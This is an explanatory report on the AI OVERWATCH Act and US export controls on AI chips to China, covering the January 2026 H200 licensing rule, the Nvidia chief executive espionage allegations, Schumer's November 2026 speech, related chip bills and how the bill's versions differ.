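# Schumer's November 2026 push for the AI OVERWATCH Act after the Nvidia scandal

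## How the United States controlled AI chip exports to China before the bill

The AI OVERWATCH Act is a bill in the US Congress that would ban sales of the strongest AI chips to China and a few other countries, and give Congress a chance to block sales of somewhat weaker ones. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025. On November 10, 2026, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass it quickly. Two days earlier, Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, had opened an inquiry into a relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a person suspected of working for Chinese intelligence.

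The bill would change the existing licensing system. Much of the dispute over the bill concerns how two administrations have used that system since 2022.

### What the chips do and why China wants American ones

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. Developers need them for both training and inference. In training, the chips process huge datasets and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or perform tasks. Calculating speed matters a great deal in training. Inference often depends as much on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, so a chip with modest calculating speed can still be very useful for it.

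American companies, chiefly Nvidia and its rival AMD, design the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using equipment from American, Japanese and Dutch firms. China also designs AI chips, the best known being Huawei's Ascend line, but they trail Nvidia's in performance. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, puts more weight on quantity, noting that Chinese factories cannot make nearly as many advanced chips as Chinese AI companies want. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls this shortage "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI." In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company becoming the world's AI leader within five years at no more than 20 percent, citing a lack of computing power as the main reason.

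The Chinese government wants American chips, but it also wants Chinese buyers to support Chinese chipmakers. It has more than once told companies to hold off on purchases that the United States had just allowed.

### Who decides on an export

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Congress has passed much of its power over exports to the president, most recently in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, part of that year's defense authorization law. The act covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Under its central provision, in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, "the President shall control" the export of items under US jurisdiction, their reexport from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a country. Earlier export control statutes expired unless Congress renewed them. The 2018 act has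 no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, so lawmakers have no regular occasion to reconsider its terms.

The statement of policy in the U.S. Code is loose enough that a president could cite it either to ban a chip's export or to allow it. It directs the president to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security. It also calls for keeping American companies competitive in world markets and for limiting controls to what is necessary.

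The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls day to day. BIS writes the regulations, including the performance levels above which a chip needs an export license, and rules on each application to ship to a given buyer. The Defense Department helps evaluate applications.

The review policy that BIS has announced for the product and destination matters most to an applicant. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" BIS weighs the particular sale without that presumption. The difference is large in practice, but a presumption of denial is not a ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS clarified in October 2023 that officials could still consider and approve individual applications under it.

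Congress can monitor export licensing but has no vote on individual licenses. A 2025 law requires BIS to report every year on its licensing and its checks of foreign buyers, and BIS shares confidential lists of applications with the committees. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee can make such information public, as Mast did on November 19, 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes that release as the most detailed disclosure in the act's history. Members who object to a license can hold hearings and write letters, but to stop it against the administration's wishes they would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto.

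### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The first Trump administration mostly restricted exports company by company. It placed Chinese firms such as Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom Americans may not ship controlled goods without a license. In October 2022, the Biden administration also began restricting exports of advanced chips to all of China, based on the chips' performance.

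The new limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. These chips fell just below the threshold but were still good enough for serious work, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is computing power relative to chip size. Nvidia then designed the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which made it well suited to inference. In its last weeks the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant partly to keep China from obtaining computing power through third countries. The second Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

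In April 2025 the new administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 in China, which amounted to a ban. By July the administration had reversed itself. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and of AMD's comparable MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service said such a deal might conflict with the Constitution, which prohibits taxes on exports, and with the Export Control Reform Act, which prohibits BIS from collecting fees for export licenses. Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks Chinese officials more likely wanted to protect domestic chipmakers and press for something better than the H20.

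On December 8, 2025, according to JD Supra, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, defended the change by arguing that Washington would have more leverage if Chinese AI systems ran on American chips than if China built its own.

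### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the announcement into effect with a regulation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It took effect on January 15, 2026, two days after BIS filed it. BIS held no public comment period because the 2018 act exempts export control rules from that step.

The rule moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with memory chips, under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers would score 16,000. BIS named the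 H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell chips do not, and applications to export them still face presumed denial.

To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify a series of things and supply evidence for some of them:

- Sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
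- The buyer is not a military or military-intelligence user, and no such user will get remote access to the chips over the internet.
- The buyer screens its own customers. The exporter must hand BIS the buyer's screening procedures, a description of its physical security and a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
- An independent laboratory based in the United States will check every shipment there before it leaves. The lab may test a sample and need not examine each chip.
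- Exports of the chip to China will not exceed 50 percent of its US sales.

The last of these is looser than it first appears. The binding text limits the total processing performance exported to China to half the amount shipped to US customers since the chip first went on sale to them. BIS's introduction to the rule describes the cap as a share of shipments, which generally gives the same result because the same chip is on both sides of the comparison. The cap is loose because it counts all US sales since the chip's US launch. If American customers have bought a million units over two years, the cap is 500,000, even if they bought very few in the past six months, and it rises with each further US sale. Khawam estimates that the cap would allow exports to China of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

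BIS committed to "routinely" confirming the certifications, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubt that it can, because a buyer can move chips elsewhere once they are inside China.

The 25 percent charge is a tariff on imports into the United States, separate from the rule's conditions. The administration introduced it in parallel with the rule, and it uses the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). An import tariff can apply to chips bound for China because the rule's easier review covers only chips shipped from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments to China from any other country remain under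 presumed denial. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States, where the tariff is due and the laboratory tests the chip, before it can go on to China. The arrangement also looks like a way around the prohibition on export taxes, though critics still question whether it is lawful.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved about 879,000, roughly a quarter. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it alleges have Chinese military backing. Selling to them does not by itself break the rule, which uses separate definitions of a military user to decide who is excluded. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department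 Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressured staff to speed up H200 approvals.

The approval figures that the bill's supporters cite do not show how many chips reached China. The license tables that Mast released are dated May 11, 2026, and labeled "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported. In July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licenses that Beijing was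 granting one case at a time. Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper line, which includes the H200, to China in its third quarter. By November 17 it was no longer shipping them, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported. For much of 2026, Beijing's caution probably held down deliveries more than Washington's conditions did.

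### What an administration could change alone

Between April and December 2025, the Trump administration banned the H20, allowed it again and then opened the way for a much stronger chip. Congress voted on none of these steps, and the law did not require it to, because the thresholds, the review policy and the 50 percent cap exist only in regulations or in decisions that BIS makes under them. BIS could also raise the limit of 21,000 without a vote and bring Blackwell chips under case-by-case review, or it could approve a Blackwell sale under the present rule despite its presumption against approval. A later president could likewise tighten the controls again without Congress.

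In September 2025, before the H200 decision, the Congressional Research Service had raised the option of Congress writing the BIS rules issued since 2022 into statute. Mast went further on December 19, eleven days after Trump's announcement and almost four weeks before the BIS rule took effect, when he introduced a bill modeled on the way Congress oversees arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill would mainly require the administration to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries and give lawmakers 30 days to respond.

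## What was alleged about Jensen Huang, and what Schumer asked for on November 10

Mast's bill had been before Congress for almost eleven months when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became the subject of spying allegations. Schumer gave his speech two days after Nvidia opened its inquiry and two days before Huang resigned. Schumer was responding to press reports and a short company statement, and no investigator had yet established anything.

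### From the first reports to Huang's return

The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had discovered a close relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen and chip buyer, and had determined that she was passing information to Beijing. The two are not related. Associated Press' *Nvidia investigating whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026) dates that report to October, though the story became a political crisis only on the weekend of November 8. The Financial Times had also linked Huang to a suspected spy, as MacDonald noted in *NVIDIA is investigating reports that CEO Jensen Huang was the target* (2026). The main events of the next two weeks were these:

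- On Sunday, November 8, Nvidia's board announced an inquiry into reports that Huang had been the "target of a foreign intelligence effort." A committee of independent directors would run it with outside lawyers. Huang stayed on as chief executive.
- On November 9 Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, asked for a full briefing. He also called on the House to pass an annual defense bill with limits on chip sales to China, according to The Straits Times' *US House Democratic leader says lawmakers need answers on Nvidia* (2026).
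- On November 10 Schumer spoke in the Senate.
- On November 12 Huang resigned. By then the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons had demanded that the administration preserve its Nvidia records, as Sinkewicz reported in *Democratic senators demand NVIDIA records from Trump administration* (2026).
- On November 23 the board reinstated Huang as chief executive, president and director. Only the week before, it had said that it did not intend to bring him back.

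The reversal had more than one possible cause. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Trump assured the board that Huang posed no risk to national security. *Schumer puts Nvidia, Trump on notice after Huang reinstatement* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Trump told an interviewer his "intervention was very important". Money may also have mattered, since Huang's departure had contributed to a sharp fall in technology shares, and Nvidia's stock shot up when he returned. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which researches the power of technology companies, suspected that the market drop was behind the decision. Neither explanation shows whether the allegations are true, and neither does Huang's resignation or return.

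### What Huang admitted, and what remains suspicion

Huang has admitted the affair. He told the board that he had been intimate with a business executive, and wrote to Nvidia's employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife and took "full responsibility". In the letter, he did not name Alice Huang or address her apparent ties to Beijing, but he mentioned the national security concerns in the news reports and promised to cooperate with the inquiry.

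US officials' suspicions concern Alice Huang's conduct more than Jensen Huang's. News accounts differ on how sure the officials are. The Associated Press reported that the agencies had "determined" that she was feeding information directly to Beijing, while AsiaOne's *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman* (2026) says they only suspect her. The Straits Times' *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese exec accused of spying* (2026) says that, according to the New York Times, she was recruited to gather intelligence. All three outlets are relaying the New York Times' reporting, so their agreement on the main point adds little to its credibility. It is also unclear what information she allegedly obtained.

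Jensen Huang says he does not believe she is a Chinese asset. He told House questioners on December 1 that he had not believed it, according to Desjardins's *Huang tells Congress he didn't believe affair partner was Chinese spy* (2026), and he maintained this before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He also testified that the government never gave him a defensive briefing, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). In a defensive briefing, officials warn a person that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them. Trump said he believed Huang's account. China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as groundless and an attempt to smear Beijing.

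Jensen Huang's denial covers only what he knew and believed, so it could be honest even if Alice Huang was working for Chinese intelligence all along. Beijing denied the whole story, but a government would be expected to do so whether or not it was true.

As of November 11, no finding had established that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that anyone had compromised company secrets, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). Nvidia's board had said on November 8 that it had "no reason to believe" that either national security or Nvidia's secrets had suffered, but it said this on the day it announced the inquiry, before the inquiry could produce any findings. Congress was still gathering evidence in December. By then, some senators had claimed more than anyone had shown. Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's Republican chair, opened its hearing by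 saying that "our national security was jeopardized" and that the committee would find out how.

### Alice Huang and Megaspeed

Alice Huang, who also goes by Huang Le, began her career as a television journalist in China. According to AsiaOne, she then reportedly worked in banking and investment management. She became a top executive at Megaspeed International, a data center company in Singapore. Photographs and videos show her with Jensen Huang at events in 2024 and 2025, and one picture from Taipei accompanies Scribner's profile, *What we know about the mystery woman* (2026). Megaspeed said in mid-November that she had not worked there for over a year (Viviani, *Megaspeed*, 2026). If that is right, she had left by the autumn of 2025 and had no part as an employee in what the company did with its chips afterward.

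Megaspeed matters more than the affair for judging the chip bills. The company became one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia, buying more than $4.8 billion worth of its chips over two years, according to the New York Times. The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed then arranged to send nearly $12 billion of top chips to Chinese companies. That would be about five times the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in its third quarter of 2026.

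The two newspapers' figures appear to conflict, since a company cannot pass on $12 billion of chips if it has bought only $4.8 billion. They may cover different periods, or the larger figure may include complete servers, which cost more than the chips inside them. Nvidia also sells many of its chips to computer makers, so a buyer can acquire them without buying directly from Nvidia. "Arranged to send" is a weaker claim than "sent". The $12 billion is best read as a newspaper's estimate of the size of the deals, not as a measure of how many chips are now in China.

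A data center company outside China can serve Chinese customers by shipping machines to China, which is smuggling if the shipment needs a license and has none, or by keeping the machines where they are and selling remote access to them. Senators were worried about both. In his opening statement, Scott referred to reports of chips diverted to Chinese-owned companies and of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

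US authorities had scrutinized Megaspeed's purchases of export-controlled Nvidia chips before the affair became public, according to The Business Times' *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman accused of spying* (2026), and Singapore had also looked into possible transfers to China. By late November, the Justice and Commerce Departments were investigating whether buyers of Nvidia chips had illegally sent them on to China, and Commerce had placed restrictions on seven Asian firms, Nash reported. Jensen Huang planned to tell senators that Nvidia did not knowingly sell to any company that diverted chips, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). At the hearing, he conceded that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips.

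### Schumer's speech

Schumer made three demands on the Senate floor on Tuesday, November 10, according to IANS. He wanted Congress to move quickly on three bipartisan bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. He wanted the intelligence committees of both chambers briefed immediately on suspected Chinese attempts to extract information from Nvidia and other American AI companies. He also called for "a full accounting for Trump's failure to address foreign espionage" in the technology industry. Warren and Republican Jim Banks had already issued a joint statement calling for stronger export controls.

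The request for a briefing addressed the allegations more directly than any other part of the speech. Members of the intelligence committees can see classified material, so they could compare the newspaper accounts with the intelligence behind them, which neither the public nor most of Congress can do.

Schumer's charge against Trump depends on what the president knew and when. On November 8, reporters asked Trump whether he wished he had acted on the intelligence when he was briefed about spying. In the Associated Press account, he did not dispute that there had been a briefing. He called Huang "an honorable guy" and said that he "probably has an excuse for it." If officials had told Trump about the suspected operation and Huang is right that nobody warned him, then the government knew of a threat to the head of the country's most important chip company and left him exposed to it. That would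 substantially support Schumer's charge. But a reporter's question is weak evidence of what a briefing contained. Counterintelligence officers also sometimes hold back a warning to protect a source or keep watching a suspect, so a failure to warn Huang would not by itself show neglect.

The three bills have a looser connection to the scandal. None is a counterespionage measure. Someone who learned Nvidia's plans through a relationship with its chief executive would not need an export license to pass them on, and tighter licensing would not have prevented the affair. The bills relate to the scandal partly because of Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of chips, and partly because of Huang's access to the president. Huang served on a presidential advisory council, and Trump had cultivated a personal relationship with him while loosening some export controls, as Roll Call's *AI export controls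 debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) had noted in September. Lawmakers who already thought Nvidia had too much influence over licensing could take the affair as one more reason not to leave the decisions to the administration. This political argument for the AI OVERWATCH Act would hold to some degree even if Alice Huang had no ties to Chinese intelligence.

### The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act

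The AI OVERWATCH Act works through export licenses, which smugglers do not apply for. The Chip Security Act addresses chips that are diverted after a sale. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate bill. It would require advanced chips to carry a location-tracking mechanism, and exporters would have to notify the government if a product left its intended destination or was tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42 to 0 in March 2026.

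This bill comes closest of the three to addressing the allegations about Megaspeed. A working tracker could show that a data center in Southeast Asia had sent its machines on to China, but it would not show that a Chinese company was renting them remotely, because the machines would not move.

The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led an industry campaign against Cotton's bill. In a September letter to congressional leaders, the groups argued that the bill would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted." The worry has some basis, because Beijing had already cited security concerns when it told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, and a tracking requirement would give it an argument to use with buyers in other countries. Those buyers might not care enough to choose a weaker chip, though.

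The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. China's chipmakers depend on American, Japanese and Dutch equipment, as TSMC does, so American controls do little if an ally's companies fill the orders. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the bill with Schumer, the Idaho Republican Jim Risch and the New Jersey Democrat Andy Kim. According to Roll Call, it would direct the Commerce and State Departments to work with allied countries on controls that keep this equipment from chipmakers in adversary nations. If an ally did not adopt such controls, the United States would apply its own export controls and licensing requirements to equipment made by that ally's companies.

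That fallback is the contentious part. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. American industry groups also warned of diplomatic damage. Supporters see the threat as leverage for Washington, since an ally that expects American controls either way has less to lose by adopting its own. The Chinese government said earlier in the year that these and similar measures "would severely undermine the international economic and trade order".

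The MATCH Act would limit China's ability to make its own chips, while the other two would limit its ability to get American ones. Schumer's support for the MATCH Act is also the easiest to put a date on, because he was an original sponsor long before anyone outside government was discussing Alice Huang.

### The same demands before the scandal

By November 2026, Schumer had been attacking Trump over chip sales for eleven months. On December 9, 2025, the day after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, Schumer said on the Senate floor that the president was "selling out America for his own ego and his own gain" (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*). On May 12, 2026, before Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, Schumer urged him not to compromise on semiconductors and AI for the sake of a deal (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer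 Floor Remarks*).

Schumer returned to the subject repeatedly in September, as Xi prepared for a state visit to Washington. On September 14 he called for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration tests powerful AI models, keeps advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching China, and would defend hospitals, power grids and other services against AI-enabled cyberattacks. He announced no new bill, and the local news report *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) noted that his statement gave no date for the briefing.

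A few days later, in a floor speech on September 17 or 18, Schumer said that Trump should treat access to advanced chips and manufacturing equipment as nonnegotiable in the talks with Xi. He backed a bipartisan proposal to add limits to the annual defense bill (the NDAA), but did not name the measure or say which chips it would cover, according to *Schumer urges Trump to block advanced AI chip sales to China* (2026). He also argued for pairing export restrictions with domestic safety rules, and rejected the idea that such rules would cause American companies to lose their lead.

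On September 23, while Xi was in Washington, Schumer held a news conference with Warren and Kim to press Republicans for votes on export control bills, including Cotton's and the one Schumer had introduced with Ricketts. Schumer said Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race" and "could take action today" to stop. White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that Democrats had stood by while the Biden administration let critical technologies flow overseas, and that Trump had imposed "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

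Both sides overstated their case. The administration had opened the way for Nvidia to sell China a much stronger chip than Biden's controls had allowed, which is hard to reconcile with Desai's claim. Schumer's point was stronger as a warning about what the policy permitted than as a description of what China had received, because few H200s had arrived by then. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter, and it had said that the licenses had drawn little interest.

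Schumer's call for legislation on November 10 mostly repeated these earlier speeches. The scandal led him to add the charge that Trump had neglected foreign espionage, and to ask for a different kind of briefing. In September he had wanted all senators to be briefed on policy, but now he wanted the intelligence committees to be briefed on a particular suspected operation.

### A minority leader with a majority on the way

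Schumer could not bring any of the three bills to a vote, because the majority leader decides which legislation reaches the Senate floor and Republicans would hold that position until January 2027. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so Republicans could not pass ordinary legislation without help from Democrats. This gave Schumer, as minority leader, a say over the defense bill, but he could not force Republicans to keep a provision that they or the White House wanted out.

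Schumer's position was about to improve because Democrats had flipped nine Republican Senate seats in the November election and won a 56-seat majority in the next Congress (Rosenberg, 2026, *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises ‘Economic Populism’*). A bill that Republicans ignored in November could come back in January under a leader who supported it. Democrats would also chair the committees, which would give them much more power to investigate. But they would still need some Republican votes to end debate, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

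Schumer first had to win reelection as Democratic leader. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged him with support from progressives, many of whom wanted a more aggressive approach to Trump. It was the first contested race for a top Democratic leadership post in Congress since 1994. Schumer won on December 1, reportedly by 38 votes to 12, and will become majority leader in the new Congress, according to Jalonick and Cappelletti's *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

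A leader in that position had good reason to be seen confronting the president. This may account for some of the speech's sharpness, but it does not explain the policy, which Schumer had been pressing since the previous December. On November 23, he answered Huang's reinstatement with a promise that Democrats would "wield their full power to investigate", referring to powers his party would not have until January.

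## Telling the versions of the bill apart: sponsors, dates and provisions

The AI OVERWATCH Act existed in at least five versions by November 10, 2026, when Schumer urged Congress to pass it. The first contains no lasting ban on any chip. Later versions ban the strongest chips indefinitely, but the one in the Senate's defense package bans them for 18 months. Press accounts sometimes mix these up, so a claim about what "the bill" does may be true of only some versions.

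### The texts in order

- On December 18, 2025, Mast introduced H.R. 6875. Accounts that give December 19 are a day off. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) has a single class of "covered" chips, whose sale to a country of concern needs a license and 30 days' notice to Congress.
- On January 21, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version, 42 to 2. It added a second class, "restricted" chips, for which BIS would have to refuse every license, as Khawam describes.
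- On April 30, 2026, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a Senate bill, S. 4456. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) has the same two classes. Banks announced it on May 4.
- In late June 2026, Mast proposed adding the bill to the House version of the NDAA. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 27, matches S. 4456 almost word for word. It adds a clause on resolutions to block a sale, and a yearly Pentagon report on the Chinese military's use of AI.
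- By July 14, 2026, a softer version was in the manager's package for the Senate NDAA, the set of agreed amendments that the senators in charge of the bill add together.
- On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chair, agreed to attach a version to the final defense bill that the two chambers were negotiating. As of December 4 the negotiators had not released the text.

*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a summary from the sponsor, is the best guide to the July version. For the December version there are only press reports, such as *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Both kinds of source are weaker evidence than a bill text, because a version may contain provisions that they don't mention.

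### Sponsors and their committees

Mast's six original cosponsors were all Republicans: Bill Huizenga, John Moolenaar, Young Kim, Keith Self, Rick Crawford and Darin LaHood. Huizenga, Kim and Self sit with Mast on the Foreign Affairs Committee, which received the bill. Moolenaar chairs the select committee on competition with China, and Crawford chairs the Intelligence Committee.

The *AI OVERWATCH Act* page on PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, lists 19 cosponsors who had signed on by January 22, 2026. Three were Democrats, all from the Foreign Affairs Committee. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, joined on the day of the committee vote, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Brad Sherman joined the day after. The bill had no Democratic cosponsors in the days before the vote, when, according to Khawam, several conservative influencers attacked it as a Democratic project.

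The Senate bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors from the start. Banks, a Republican, was joined by Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Elizabeth Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement from a group that lobbies for a tougher policy toward China, lists Warren as co-lead. Schumer was not an original sponsor.

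S. 4456 went to the Banking Committee, which handles export controls in the Senate. Banks, Ricketts and Cortez Masto are members, and Warren is the senior Democrat. Cotton chairs the Intelligence Committee, and Shaheen is the senior Democrat on Foreign Relations. Banks, Warren, Cotton and Shaheen also sit on Armed Services, which writes the Senate's NDAA. The bill therefore had sponsors on both the committee that could hold it up and the committee that could add it to the NDAA.

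### What each text contains

| Text | Ban on the strongest chips | Cancels existing licenses | Freezes new licenses | Strategy required | Exemption for trusted US companies | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, Dec. 18, 2025 | None | Yes | Yes | "National security strategy" | Yes | A topic for the strategy; a security standard for trusted companies |
| House committee text, Jan. 21, 2026 | No end date | Yes | Yes | Victory Strategy | Yes | Probably as in S. 4456 |
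| Senate bill, S. 4456, Apr. 30, 2026 | No end date | Yes | Yes | Victory Strategy | Yes | A security standard for trusted companies |
| Mast's NDAA amendment, June 27, 2026 | No end date | Yes | Yes | Victory Strategy | Yes | As in S. 4456 |
| Senate NDAA package, July 14, 2026 (sponsor's summary) | 18 months | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Victory Strategy | Not mentioned | Commerce must certify that an export will not enable unauthorized use |
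| Final NDAA, Dec. 4, 2026 (press report) | At least 18 months | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Targets Chinese use of chips in data centers abroad |

### How long the ban lasts

Under the original House bill, BIS could have approved a sale of any chip, including Blackwell, once a temporary freeze had ended and Congress had received notice. The January rewrite barred such sales of restricted chips, the class that includes Blackwell. Under S. 4456 and Mast's June amendment, BIS "shall deny all licenses" to export these chips to countries of concern. Neither text has an expiry date or a presidential waiver.

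The July version put an end date on the ban. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report that Banks reposted, described the change as a cut from two years to 18 months. That does not fit S. 4456, which has no two-year ban. The report may have had an unpublished draft in view, or the two years may come from a different clause of the bill. For 24 months after the Commerce Department submits its strategy, BIS may not change the performance levels that define covered and restricted chips. After that, BIS could raise the levels and so release some chips from the ban, but only under several conditions:

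- The change must not harm national security.
- The Operating Committee for Export Policy, on which several departments sit, must approve it by majority vote.
- Commerce must consult the two congressional committees and send them an updated strategy at least 30 days before the change takes effect.

Compared with S. 4456, the July text therefore lost more than six months. The April bill keeps the ban until BIS satisfies those conditions or Congress repeals it, whereas an 18-month ban lapses unless Congress renews it. If the president signed the defense bill in late December 2026 and the period ran from that day, the ban would end in late June 2028, nearly seven months before Trump's term does. Blackwell sales would then depend again on BIS's own rules, which it can change without congressional approval.

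Banks presents the ban as confirming existing policy. *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the May announcement, describes the bill as writing "President Trump's prohibition" into law so that the most capable chips would not reach adversaries "under any circumstances". The July summary dropped the last phrase. Both overstate the strictness of current policy, which is only a presumption of denial. A statutory ban, even for 18 months, would take away a choice the administration now has.

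### Canceling old licenses and freezing new ones

Every text from December 2025 to June 2026 would cancel all existing licenses for covered chips to countries of concern on the day the bill became law. The provision also covers a subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia, if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. S. 4456 makes no exception for orders already placed. Of the roughly 879,000 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026, those not yet delivered would need new licenses, while chips already in China would stay there.

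BIS would then have to refuse new applications until 14 days after Commerce sent Congress its strategy. Unlike the December 2025 House text, S. 4456 also requires BIS to refuse each application within one business day. This would prevent BIS from holding applications during the freeze and approving them together when it ended. Exporters would have to reapply after the freeze, and BIS would have to give Congress 30 days' notice before approving any application. The first sale could therefore happen no sooner than about 44 days after Congress received the strategy.

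None of the published texts sets a deadline for the strategy or requires Congress to approve it. The bill's sponsors wanted to limit the executive's discretion over chip exports, but these omissions leave it a great deal of discretion over when licensing resumes. An administration eager to sell could submit a thin document within weeks and start licensing again soon after, while one that opposed sales could withhold the document and prolong the freeze for years.

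It is uncertain whether the July version keeps the cancellation and the freeze. Banks's July summary mentions neither, but that is weak evidence that they were dropped, because his May summary and FDD Action's summary of S. 4456 also omit them, and S. 4456 contains both. A stronger reason for doubt is that Banks described the July version as codifying the controls in the January 2026 rule that allowed H200 sales. It would be odd to codify that rule and also cancel every license issued under it. If both provisions were dropped, Nvidia's customers in China could keep their H200 approvals, and the July text would be much milder in its first months than S. 4456.

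### The strategy

The strategy was fairly narrow at first. Under the December 2025 bill, Commerce and six other departments and offices would set out what countries of concern should be able to do with American chips and chipmaking equipment through "physical and remote access". The Director of National Intelligence would separately assess how many AI chips China could make in fiscal year 2026.

That assessment had to cover whether China would slow its own chip program if it could buy American chips, a central question in the dispute over H200 sales. An intelligence finding that Beijing would press ahead regardless would considerably weaken David Sacks's case for the sales, and the opposite finding would strengthen it.

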